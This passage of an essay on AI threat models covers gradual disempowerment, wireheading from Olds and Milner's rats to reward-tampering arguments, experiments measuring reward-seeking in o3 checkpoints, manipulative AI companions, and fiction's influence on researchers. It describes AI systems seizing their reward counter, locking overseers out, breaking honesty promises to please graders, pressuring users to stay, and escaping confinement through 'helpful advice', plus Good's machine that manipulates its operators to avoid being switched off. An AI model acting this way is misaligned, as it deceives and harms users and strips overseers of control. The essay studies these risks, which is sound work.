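- taxing AI revenue
- developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests
- restricting what AI systems may own.

The last of these conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property so that they have something to lose by fighting. A society that followed this proposal to avoid a war might speed up the transfer of its economy to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits of this kind to work mostly as stopgaps, because companies and countries that ignore them will profit. They think nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

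### Whether people would resist

In *R.U.R.*, people stop having children and order more robots. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks real people would not be so passive, and criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers struck for rules on the use of AI, and opponents of AI have since gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

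Jedlička also doubts the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tighter control over how companies deploy AI. He expects paths that branch and sometimes reverse. He thinks both very advanced AI and the expectation of it could cause serious upheaval, and he imagines a conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people it has displaced.

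This is a strong objection to the claim that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker one to the claim that it would happen. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. The writers' strike worked because the studios needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of need. Resistance should therefore work best early, when wages may still be rising and fewer people see a reason to resist.

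Differences between countries are a stronger objection to the argument. Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss as "global and permanent" because, they argue, a country that keeps people in charge will fall behind those that don't. But a country can fall far behind and still govern itself, as long as nobody conquers it or buys it up. For the loss to be global, competition would have to end such countries' self-government as well as make them poorer.

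## Wireheading in people and in machines

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever for hours to send a small current into their own brains. Later writers took the term "wireheading" from the wire that carried the current, and it now covers two threat models. In the human version, pleasure displaces every other aim, and people decline without being attacked. In the machine version, an AI takes over the signal that scores its work, which can lead to conflict with humans.

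### Olds and Milner's rats

Olds and Milner, then at McGill University, fixed an electrode in each rat's brain and put the rat in a box with a lever that sent a weak current through the electrode when pressed. Later they cut the current to check whether the rats were pressing the lever for the stimulation. Rats with an electrode in the septal area, deep in the front half of the brain, spent 75% to 92% of the session pressing while the current was on, and about a fifth or less with the current off. One rat reached 1,920 presses an hour, or roughly one every two seconds. Rats with the electrode in some other places ignored or avoided the lever.

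Later accounts of Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment usually add that the rats died from stimulating themselves. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, writes that they lost all interest in food, water, sleep and sex. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, by Turchin and a co-author, cites the 1954 paper for the claim that rats pressed a lever for cocaine until they starved. But the rats in that paper received electrical stimulation, and Olds and Milner killed them afterwards to check where the electrodes were. The starvation comes from later work. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats one hour a day to press for food or for current, and some pressed for current until they starved. Valenstein and Beer (1964) had left the lever available day and night for weeks, and their rats pressed it often but also ate, slept and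 kept their weight. So an animal can choose stimulation over food when it has little time to get either, which is much weaker than the claim in the later accounts.

It is also uncertain whether the rats enjoyed it, since pressing a lever only shows what a rat will work for. From the late 1980s, the psychologist Kent Berridge and his colleagues separated "wanting" from "liking" by watching rats' faces. Rats, much like babies, lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped seeking food but still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues. When Berridge and Valenstein (1991) used an electrode to make rats eat more, the rats' faces showed no extra pleasure in the food and, if anything, more disgust.

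A human case also suggests that wireheading may not feel blissful, though a single patient proves little. Turchin quotes a 1986 report by Portenoy and colleagues on a woman who had an electrode implanted for severe pain. It also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. She begged her family to limit her access to the device, then each time demanded it back. She also had frequent attacks of anxiety.

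If wanting can grow without liking, people could give up everything else for something they hardly enjoy. This matters for the human threat model because it undermines some writers' defense of wireheading, that a population of wireheads would at least be extremely happy.

### The older fear of comfort

The fear that ease ruins people is much older than brain electrodes. In *Degeneration* (1880), Lankester described how a young barnacle swims freely and has eyes, then glues itself to a rock by the head and loses most of what it no longer needs. He thought that easy food and safety usually have this effect on animals, and compared such animals with a healthy man who comes into a fortune. He suggested that people might be drifting towards becoming "intellectual Barnacles".

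J. B. S. Haldane's "The Last Judgment" (1927) is an imagined history of the far future, in which people live for about three thousand years and devote themselves to art, music and personal relationships. They draw their power from the tides, which gradually changes the Moon's orbit, and they seldom look more than a million years ahead. Eventually the Moon breaks up and destroys life on Earth, and only the descendants of a small group who left for Venus survive. The people on Earth neglect this distant problem because they are content, not because they are stupid or weak.

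Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937) came closest to describing Olds and Milner's experiment, 17 years before it. Engineers on another planet learn to broadcast sensations directly into the brain, and some people retire to bed for life to receive the programmes. Planners hope to make this available to everybody, with liquid food piped to the mouth and electric massage at the press of a button.

After 1954, novelists had a real device to work with. In Herbert W. Franke's *Der Orchideenkäfig* (1961, translated as *The Orchid Cage*), explorers of an alien city find that its machines have looked after the inhabitants so thoroughly that the inhabitants have become something like plants, fed and kept happy underground. Arkady and Boris Strugatsky's *The Final Circle of Paradise*, which Turchin dates by its 1976 translation, came out in Russian in 1965. Its drug is an electronic device that anyone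 can build from parts of an ordinary radio. Larry Niven's "Death by Ecstasy", first published in January 1969 as "The Organleggers", opens with a man who has starved to death, smiling, with a wire in his skull, and who turns out to have been murdered. Niven's stories named people addicted to such wires "wireheads".

In Stanisław Lem's *The Futurological Congress* (1971), a government that cannot feed or house its people puts drugs in the air that make them see abundance. They believe they are driving cars when they are running down the street, out of breath. The drugs give them false evidence that their lives are going well, rather than the extra pleasure a wire would give, so they are closer to the robot that hangs a cloth over its camera.

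Different people or machines are to blame in each story. Franke's machines keep humans, much as the machines imagined by Butler and Forster do. Lem's citizens never find out what is being done to them. Niven's addicts mostly buy their own wires, so a ban on wires would help in his world but not in the other two.

### Eurisko and Yudkowsky's "Uh oh"

By 1983 Douglas Lenat had reported a real case in a machine. His program Eurisko searched for discoveries in several fields and could rewrite its own rules of thumb. It gave each rule a score of up to 999. One new rule scored nearly 999, and at first Lenat's team couldn't see why. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat stopped this false credit by moving a small part of the code to where the rules couldn't change it. Yampolskiy relates that on other occasions Lenat came in to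 find that Eurisko had begun to assign as much value to avoiding errors as to making discoveries, and had then done nothing for the rest of the night.

Yudkowsky expected this to work for an early AI and fail for a very intelligent one, though he also thought a more intelligent system would need it less. People had told him that any mind must end up pursuing whatever signals its success, so a "pleasure counter" would replace the goals whose achievement it was meant to count. On this view, an AI would eventually consume solar systems to store an ever larger number.

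One of his replies is that a mind that mistakes the counter for success has no natural place to stop. It might as well mistake its belief about the counter for the counter, and then it wouldn't need to store the number at all. This reply is clever but not decisive, because a designer can specify an agent that cares only about the counter itself, and such an agent would go no further than the counter.

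Yudkowsky's better reply is that a mind chooses between futures using the goals it has now. Future pleasure can affect a decision only through the mind's expectation of it, and the mind judges what it expects by its current goals. Suppose an AI that wants to help people foresees a future in which its goal system has broken down and its counter shows an enormous number. It sees that this future helps no one, so its reaction, in Yudkowsky's words, is not "Oh boy!" but "Uh oh". It regards wireheading as a defect to guard against, as loving parents might regard a drug that would make them stop caring about their children.

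The argument works only if the AI already has a goal about something other than its own score. Yudkowsky could assume this because he was proposing to build such an AI. Others have asked what happens if an AI has no such goal.

### Points and clean kitchens

Take the kitchen robot again, over 100 steps of time. Let $r_t$ be the points its counter registers at step $t$, and let $s_t$ be the actual state of the kitchen. Let $c(s_t)$ equal 1 if the kitchen is clean and 0 if it is not. A reward maximiser and a robot that values clean kitchens then have different objectives:

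$$U_{\text{reward}} = \sum_{t=1}^{100} r_t, \qquad\qquad U_{\text{clean}} = \sum_{t=1}^{100} c(s_t).$$

The robot earns 1 point for each step it spends keeping the kitchen clean. It could instead spend ten steps rewiring the counter. It would earn nothing during those steps, but afterwards the counter would register 10 points a step whatever happened in the kitchen.

| | Clean for 100 steps | Tamper for 10 steps, then collect |
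|---|---|---|
| $U_{\text{reward}}$ | 100 | 900 |
| $U_{\text{clean}}$ | 100 | 0 |

Both robots can predict all four numbers. The one that values clean kitchens knows perfectly well that tampering would bring 900 points, and has no use for them. The reward maximiser tampers, and it doesn't need to be confident that the rewiring will work. Let $p$ be the probability of success, and suppose that after a failure it can go back to cleaning for the remaining 90 steps. Tampering is then the better bet when

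$$900\,p + 90\,(1-p) > 100, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{1}{81}.$$

Until the robot can reach the counter, the two objectives lead to identical behaviour, so a designer who watches it clean can't tell which one it has.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied the general case in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their idealised agents have unlimited computing power and a "delusion box", a program that lets them change their own observations however they like. They argue that an agent that maximises reward will use the box to show itself the highest reward, and that an agent that tries to predict its observations will use it to make them trivially predictable. They argue that an agent that seeks knowledge won't use the box, because it would hide the world the agent is trying to learn about.

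Their goal-seeking agent also uses the box, because the goal they gave it is a test of what it observes. Suppose a robot's goal is for the kitchen to look clean through its camera. Its best efforts at cleaning would make the camera show a clean kitchen for 80 of the 100 steps. If it instead spends ten steps painting a picture of a clean kitchen and hanging it in front of the lens, it gets 90 clean views, so it paints. This surprising result seems to contradict Yudkowsky, but his argument protects only a goal that refers to the kitchen itself. A designer who can reward only what a camera shows may find it hard to give a robot that goal.

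*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, centres on this difficulty. They imagine a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's observations fit two hypotheses equally well, that its reward depends on the number on the box or that it depends on the number the camera reads. It can easily test which is true by holding paper marked 1 in front of the camera. It receives a reward of 1, which shows that the camera's reading determines its reward, so it now has reason to control the camera and no reason to improve the world.

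Their conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that the agent plans rationally over the long run, that it has no strong built-in bias towards the designer's intended hypothesis, and that it loses little by running the test. They suggest ways to avoid this outcome, such as training an AI to imitate people. For current systems, the most questionable assumption is that a system trained with rewards will pursue reward at all. Training uses rewards to adjust the system, and may leave it with habits that happened to score well but no desire for reward, just as a rat that has never touched the lever has no desire to press it.

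### Why a wirehead might lock the door

A wireheaded machine may be dangerous as well as useless, although Eurisko's idle nights suggest it would be harmless. Yampolskiy notes that nobody would have any reason to pay for such a machine. Its owners would scrap it, and if the machine can foresee this, it has a reason not to stay idle.

Without the limit of 100 steps, the robot would collect 10 points a step until somebody repaired the counter. If the chance of a repair is 1 in 20 at each step, the robot can expect about 20 more steps, worth 200 points. Locking the kitchen door might reduce that chance to 1 in 1,000, which would raise the expected total to about 10,000 points. The reward per step is the same, so all the gain comes from keeping people away from the counter, and there is always some remaining risk to reduce. The chess robot bolts a plate over its switch for the same kind of reason.

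Ring and Orseau reached a similar result with a model in which the environment can rewrite an agent's code. Once an agent fully controls its reward, such rewriting is the only threat left. They found that, under reasonable conditions, their reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne go further, arguing that an agent could always use extra energy to make its hold on its reward slightly more secure. It would therefore compete with people for the energy they need to grow food, and would probably win if it were far more capable than they are. Yampolskiy lists killing people to protect the reward channel among the possible results.

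The wireheading framing can lead to the same outcome as the revolt framing, a machine that shuts its owners out, though this machine would be indifferent to freedom. Whether it does so depends mostly on how far ahead it plans. A robot that considers only the next two or three steps gains almost nothing from shutting them out, whereas one that plans over years gains a great deal. This is one reason to give AI systems short tasks and no stake in what happens afterwards, but doing so is awkward for companies that want to sell systems able to work for weeks.

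Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* examines how motives of this kind, centred on doing well in training and tests, could lead to human disempowerment. It calls its analysis inherently speculative, but the motives have become easier to study.

### Reward-seeking in language models

Researchers now usually speak of "reward-seeking", which is broader than wireheading because a reward-seeker may never tamper with the counter that records its reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, also distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. A well-known game-playing program with no concept of reward did this when it learned to drive a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. A reward-seeker, by contrast, works out what will score well and does that, so it wouldn't cheat on a programming test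 if it expected a grader to notice.

This makes reward-seeking hard to detect, for the same reason that nobody can tell the two kitchen robots apart by watching them clean. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to detect it by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, and checking whether its behaviour changed to match.

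They began with choices that have no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks in a program. For each choice they generated thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts set in a world where the grader prefers one option and users, say, prefer the other. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy uses double quotation marks, the measure of reward-seeking is essentially

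$$R(\text{grader wants double, users single}) - R(\text{grader wants single, users double}).$$

A model that serves users gets a negative score, and a reward-seeker gets a positive one. The documents have to say that the grader and users want different things, because a model that learned only about the grader might reasonably infer that users want the same thing. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt wouldn't work either, because models sometimes recognise the test and choose what users want, thinking graders will reward that.

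Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified that party correctly. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the model sided more with the grader as training progressed. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against company leadership instead, so the model wasn't merely becoming easier for documents to influence.

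In the most striking test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version's honesty seems to have depended heavily on whether it predicted that honesty would score well.

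OpenAI never released these unfinished models in this form, and the trend did not appear equally on every task. It may not hold for every developer's models either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo probably had far less of this training than o3, so both findings could be right. Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, nevertheless thinks that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Some evidence from other companies' models supports this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader that neither the prompt nor its own writing had mentioned.

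Training could produce reward-seeking without anyone asking for it if reward-seeking tends to accompany the behaviour that is rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect with an equation that biologists use to track how traits spread under selection. In its simplest experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait that tended to accompany good actions also spread. A trait that tended to accompany poor actions became rarer, and one that no action displayed could not spread at all. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a formal framework for measuring such pressures. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that varied enough training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

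A rough calculation shows how. Suppose that training lasts 100 rounds, and that a strategy becomes 1.1 times as strong in every round where it works. A trick that suits only one task starts out 1,000 times as strong as guessing what the grader wants. If every round uses that task, both grow at the same rate and the trick keeps its lead. If the rounds are spread evenly over ten tasks, the trick grows in only 10 of them while guessing grows in all 100. The strength of guessing relative to the trick is then

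$$\frac{1}{1000} \times 1.1^{\,100-10} \approx 5.3.$$

But the same reasoning applies to a model that tries to do what the user wants, since that also works in every task. Variety in the training tasks explains why general motives beat narrow tricks, but not why the general motive would be the wrong one. The wrong motive wins only if the grader makes mistakes. Whenever the grader rewards something the user wouldn't want, the reward-seeker gains on the honest model, which can't catch up on tasks where both score the same. Better grading should therefore help more than narrower training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also says it is far from certain that such motives will arise, because some training techniques let well-behaved models score nearly as well.

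None of these models has taken permanent control of its own reward. The o3 experiments showed a growing tendency to care about the score, a motive that would make tampering attractive. Højmark and colleagues mention seizing the reward process only as something a reward-seeker might attempt in the extreme case.

### AI companions and seduction

The assistants that Mitelut and colleagues worried about could satisfy people by changing their desires. In the extreme case, which Yampolskiy describes, AI systems wirehead humanity into being perfectly happy with the world as it is. The two threat models overlap here, and a mild form requires only a chatbot and a company that measures how long customers use it.

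Pataranutaporn and Mahari write in *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’* that worries about AI concentrate on "subversion rather than seduction". By subversion they mean AI systems escaping human control. Seduction is the danger that people will prefer an AI friend or lover, who is always available and never difficult, to other people. They doubt that users can meaningfully consent to such a relationship when the alternative for many of them is nothing.

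An AI companion resembles the electrode in that it can reduce loneliness, which signals that a person lacks people who care about them, without providing anyone who does. For someone who would have nobody like that anyway, the relief may be purely beneficial. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did.

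In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different topics, but participants chose how long to talk. Lonely people may talk more, so this doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone lonely.

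*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), also by De Freitas and colleagues, is the study most directly relevant to wireheading. It examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the companion pressured the user to stay, for instance by making them feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. This recalls Berridge's rats, which ate more without liking the food more.

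It is unclear how many people this affects. Pataranutaporn and Mahari report that sexual role-playing was the second most popular use in a million ChatGPT logs. But *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, used OpenAI's own data and classed only 1.9% of messages as about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role-play. These figures are for ChatGPT and don't cover apps that sell companionship. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly.

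Turchin considers it very unlikely that stimulating the reward system would directly cause extinction, and argues that earlier addictions didn't ruin whole societies because they either spread slowly enough for people to develop defences or affected only a small part of the population. Electrodes have stayed rare partly because they require brain surgery costing tens of thousands of dollars. The worry for civilisation is a pleasure that spreads as fast as information and needs no surgery, at a time when machines do most of the work and fewer people have jobs. Companion apps already spread that fast, but they are far weaker than an electrode, and most users still seem to meet their basic needs.

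## How far fiction shaped researchers' threat models

The word "wirehead" comes from Larry Niven's stories, but the argument that a reward maximiser would take control of its own reward counter does not. Ring and Orseau derived it from the definition of such a machine, and Lenat accidentally ran into a small version of the problem in Eurisko. Fiction's influence is harder to determine in other cases, because several of the researchers who first expected machines to take control had read novels in which machines did.

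Popsicule's *From Jurassic Park to dreams of AI doom, pop culture shapes science* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which popular culture affects what people fear and "even what we choose to research". *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls ideas and expectations about AI "fundamentally shaped by fiction". Such claims could mean that stories gave researchers a word, a topic, a career or a belief about what will happen. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), based on interviews with young adults rather than researchers, distinguishes what people can envision from what they think is likely. A story can easily make a machine takeover imaginable, but to shape a threat model, it would also have to affect how likely a researcher thinks a takeover is, or how the researcher expects it to happen.

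### Traces of a story in a text

A story can leave four kinds of trace in a researcher's writing.

| Trace | What it can prove | How it could arise without influence |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a story | The writer knew the story by that date | The writer had the idea already and wanted a familiar example |
| Borrowing its vocabulary | The writer shares the story's language, and perhaps its assumptions | The words have other sources, such as law, farming or engineering |
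| Borrowing its structure (who acts, why, and what follows) | Descent, if the text also shares details that its argument doesn't need | Both writers drew on an older source, or reasoned their way to the same place |
| Defining a view against it | The writer expected readers to have the story in mind | The writer held the view first and met the story in readers' objections |

When researchers' threat models resemble fiction, there are three possible explanations besides influence. Novelists and researchers may both have drawn on something older, researchers may have worked the idea out independently, or they may have had the idea first and then found a story to explain it.

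Shared structure is the hardest trace of influence to judge, because two people who think carefully about a clever machine may independently conclude that it would resist being switched off. An odd detail that they share, but that the conclusion doesn't require, is much better evidence of copying. Mapmakers sometimes use the same principle, drawing a street that doesn't exist to catch people who copy their maps.

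Citations are easier to count, but they are weak evidence in both directions. Suppose that half of the researchers whom a story influenced would cite one, and that a quarter of the rest would cite one anyway because readers like examples. Finding a citation then multiplies the odds of influence by

$$\frac{0.5}{0.25} = 2, \qquad \text{and finding none multiplies them by} \qquad \frac{0.5}{0.75} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

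Someone who started at 50% would move to 67% after finding a citation and to 40% after finding none.

Researchers also rarely cite fiction in formal papers. For *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), Jordan, Mubin and colleagues searched 5,812 papers from the leading conference on how people interact with computers. Only 83 contained the phrase "science fiction" or a variant. Of those, 31 mentioned it only trivially, for example because film genres came up in a study of recommendations. Just 21, or about one in 280 of all the papers searched, named a particular work or author. The search would have missed a paper that discussed HAL without using the phrase. One paper it did find, on conflict between people and robots, takes its title from HAL's refusal to obey an astronaut. It is hard to tell from such a title whether the film suggested the research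 or only supplied its title.

### Turing and *Erewhon*

Alan Turing cited a novel when he predicted that machines would take control. In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, he argued that machines able to learn from experience would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore said people should expect the machines to take control "at some stage", "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*".

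Turing certainly knew Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. He listed it in the bibliography of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, citing the three chapters on machines and misdating the novel to 1865.

Turing's conclusion that machines would take control rests on how fast they would learn and on their not dying, whereas Butler's professor argues from how machines have evolved and how far people already depend on them. But Turing doesn't explain how control would pass to the machines, and he refers his listeners to *Erewhon* for that. So he probably took his picture of the takeover from Butler, but not his reasons for expecting one.

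Turing also described the danger without drawing on a novel. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of his 1951 remarks, from a BBC talk. Even if people kept machines "subservient" by turning off the power at strategic moments, Turing said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". His next sentence, which Wilks leaves out, compares this with the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede humanity. Although "subservient" might suggest a revolt of servants, this comparison comes from natural history and doesn't involve resentment.

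### Good's machines, with and without stories

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, wrote about intelligent machines for decades. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he predicted that a good enough machine would design a better one, causing an "explosion". He thought the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good said the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He already saw the danger in the machines' aims, but he didn't say how an aim might go wrong.

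Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, looks at first like a clear case of independent derivation. He reasons from costs:

1. Build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard.
2. At many times the expense, build one with that of a baby.
3. For a little more, build a "baby Newton".
4. Educate it, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

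Good's references include papers on computing, statistics and philosophy, but no fiction. He also notes that a selfish machine might not want to design a better one, because the better one would replace it. He proposes letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good's best-known article, raises the same difficulty and offers much the same solution. This time Good says he found the difficulty in a science fiction story about a machine that refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. The article grew out of talks he gave from October 1962, so the two passages date from about the same time. Probably the story was behind the 1962 passage too and he didn't think it needed a reference, although he may have thought of the problem himself and come across the story afterwards.

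Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need a machine that worries about its job, so this detail is the closest thing in his work to proof that he borrowed from fiction. It also shows that a paper may draw on fiction even if its reference list includes none. But the story gave him only a small objection, which he answered in a sentence.

Good's general debt to fiction is less clear. In 1965 he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people outside science fiction so seldom made this point, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He knew that novelists had made the point, but this doesn't show that he got it from them. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reads "docile" as the language of subordination.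 That is a fair reading, but the word once meant "teachable", and in Good's sentence the machine has to teach people, so his vocabulary cannot settle whether he drew on fiction.

By 1970, Good no longer trusted that people could simply switch a machine off. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, published that year, he called for an association to deal with the dangers and explained how a machine might keep itself running. It could recommend its own operators, picking older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs and having them well paid, and later replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He wrote that people should therefore watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

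In I. J. Good's account, the machine gets its way through appointments and gossip rather than a violent uprising, and he compares this to politics. A film or novel may have influenced the passage, but Good's experience of committees would explain its contents equally well.

Researchers also influenced fiction. Stanley Kubrick consulted Good and Marvin Minsky for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Arthur C. Clarke's novel credits them with the advance in neural networks that made HAL possible. Later researchers who mention HAL are therefore partly citing ideas that came from other researchers.

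### Vinge, novelist and mathematician

Fiction played a much larger part in the work of Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. About nine of the paper's 30 listed sources are fiction, including two of his own stories.

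Most of these citations are illustrations. Frank Herbert's *Dune* illustrates a law against thinking machines, and Greg Bear's "Blood Music" illustrates the world changing within hours. Vinge rejects such a law for economic and military reasons, arguing that any country that banned an advance in automation would only ensure that somebody else got it first. His forecast relies on trends in computer hardware.

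Vinge also explains how science fiction writers came to the idea. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out specifically what technology may do, and more and more of them "felt an opaque wall across the future". Vinge had run into this problem early. By his later account, he once proposed a story to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, about a human with greatly increased intelligence. Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

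Vinge's case is the strongest evidence here that fiction influenced thinking about AI risk, although writing fiction affected him more than any particular plot did. He tried to describe a mind far cleverer than his own and found that he couldn't, which led him to a claim about how little people can predict. A researcher who never wrote stories could reach the same conclusion.

His argument about confinement owes something to a familiar plot. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge asks the reader to imagine living under house arrest, with limited access to data, under "masters" who think a million times more slowly. Over some years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. The numbers are quite startling. Ten years of the prisoner's thinking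 would take up

$$\frac{10 \times 3.16 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}}{10^{6}} \approx 316\ \text{seconds}$$

of the masters' time, or a little over five minutes.

Vinge's 1993 calculation supports the claim that a confined machine could escape, but his claim that it would want to relies on readers imagining themselves in its place. A human under house arrest wants to leave, as does a captive in almost any novel. Vinge gives no reason why a machine would. Omohundro's account of instrumental goals later supplied a reason that doesn't depend on disliking captivity, so Vinge's conclusion may well be right.

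Vinge argues that rules like Asimov's Laws, if strict enough to be safe, would make a machine less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. He still calls Asimov's idea a wonderful dream and describes a "willing slave" with 1,000 times its owner's abilities, which could satisfy every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left over.

Calling a machine a "slave" doesn't always suggest that it might revolt. Hans Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993) presents future robots as a convenient product that will act for people as "literal-minded slaves", just as personal computers already do with data. Engineers had long used "master" and "slave" for pairs of devices, such as clocks, in which one controls the other, without fearing that the controlled device would rebel.

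### Darwin and the factory as common sources

Human extinction was a fairly new idea when Butler wrote. In Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, the historian explains that for most of Western history people thought nothing of value could vanish for good. When the naturalist John Ray found fossils of unknown creatures, he supposed the creatures still lived somewhere unexplored. Geologists and fossil hunters gradually won acceptance for the idea of extinction, and Darwin then placed humans among the other animals.

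After Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, anyone could wonder what might replace people, and Butler did so within four years. Turing compared being superseded by machines to being superseded by the pig or the rat, and Vinge wrote that the best analogy he could see for superhuman intelligence was the rise of humans over animals. All three describe a successor species, but Turing and Vinge could have got the idea from evolution without Butler's help.

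Industrial work is the other obvious source shared by fiction and researchers. Čapek's robots are workers, and both Good and Vinge expected machines to put people out of work. In the piece that follows Good's essay in a 1962 book, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge proposes that society pay unemployed people so well that they would willingly give up half their pay to have a job.

Of the two sources, Darwinism suggests a story in which one species replaces another and neither has a grievance, while factory labour suggests one about a mistreated worker with every reason for a grievance. Turing and Good wrote a good deal about control and replacement but almost nothing about resentment. If films and novels had been their main source, we would expect them to have borrowed resentment too, since it is the most memorable part of the plot. They may have left it out on purpose, as Yudkowsky later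 did, but neither of them argues against it.

Some writers assume that one work influenced another when they have shown only that it came first. In *History of AI Risk Thought*, pedrochaves writes that science fiction writers picked up Butler's idea, "most notably" Čapek, but offers no evidence that Čapek had read Butler. Čapek could have drawn instead on strikes, serfdom and a world war.

### Muehlhauser's timeline

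The fullest timeline of early arguments about AI as a possible catastrophe is Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), which stops at 1993. Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, believed that such ideas "grew and mutated" as they spread from person to person.

The timeline has 13 dated entries. Three cite only fiction: *R.U.R.*, "With Folded Hands", and Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977). The 1966 entry pairs D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* with a non-fiction work that makes the same argument. The other nine cite non-fiction, if Butler's letter counts as non-fiction, and three of those cite Good. Although fiction is in the minority, Muehlhauser credits it with several ideas that AI safety researchers now treat as their own.

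He does this by describing the stories in later technical terms. "With Folded Hands" becomes a case of "perverse instantiation", Bostrom's term for satisfying a goal in a way that defeats what its authors intended. That fits Williamson's robots well. Ryan's novel fits less well. It is about a program that spreads from computer to computer, gathers resources, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Muehlhauser finds three ideas in it:

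- A self-improving AI that stealthily takes over the internet. This is close to the plot, though the novel is older than the public internet.
- "Convergent instrumental subgoals". The word "convergent" makes a claim about nearly all goals, and a novel about one program can show at most that this program behaved that way.
- A "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. A program that plays dead is hiding, which is a rather different trick from being helpful.

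The descriptions also leave things out. In the entry on *R.U.R.*, robots grow in power and intelligence until they destroy humanity, with no mention of work, servitude or Radius's wish to be a master. Someone who already thought resentment was irrelevant might summarize the play this way.

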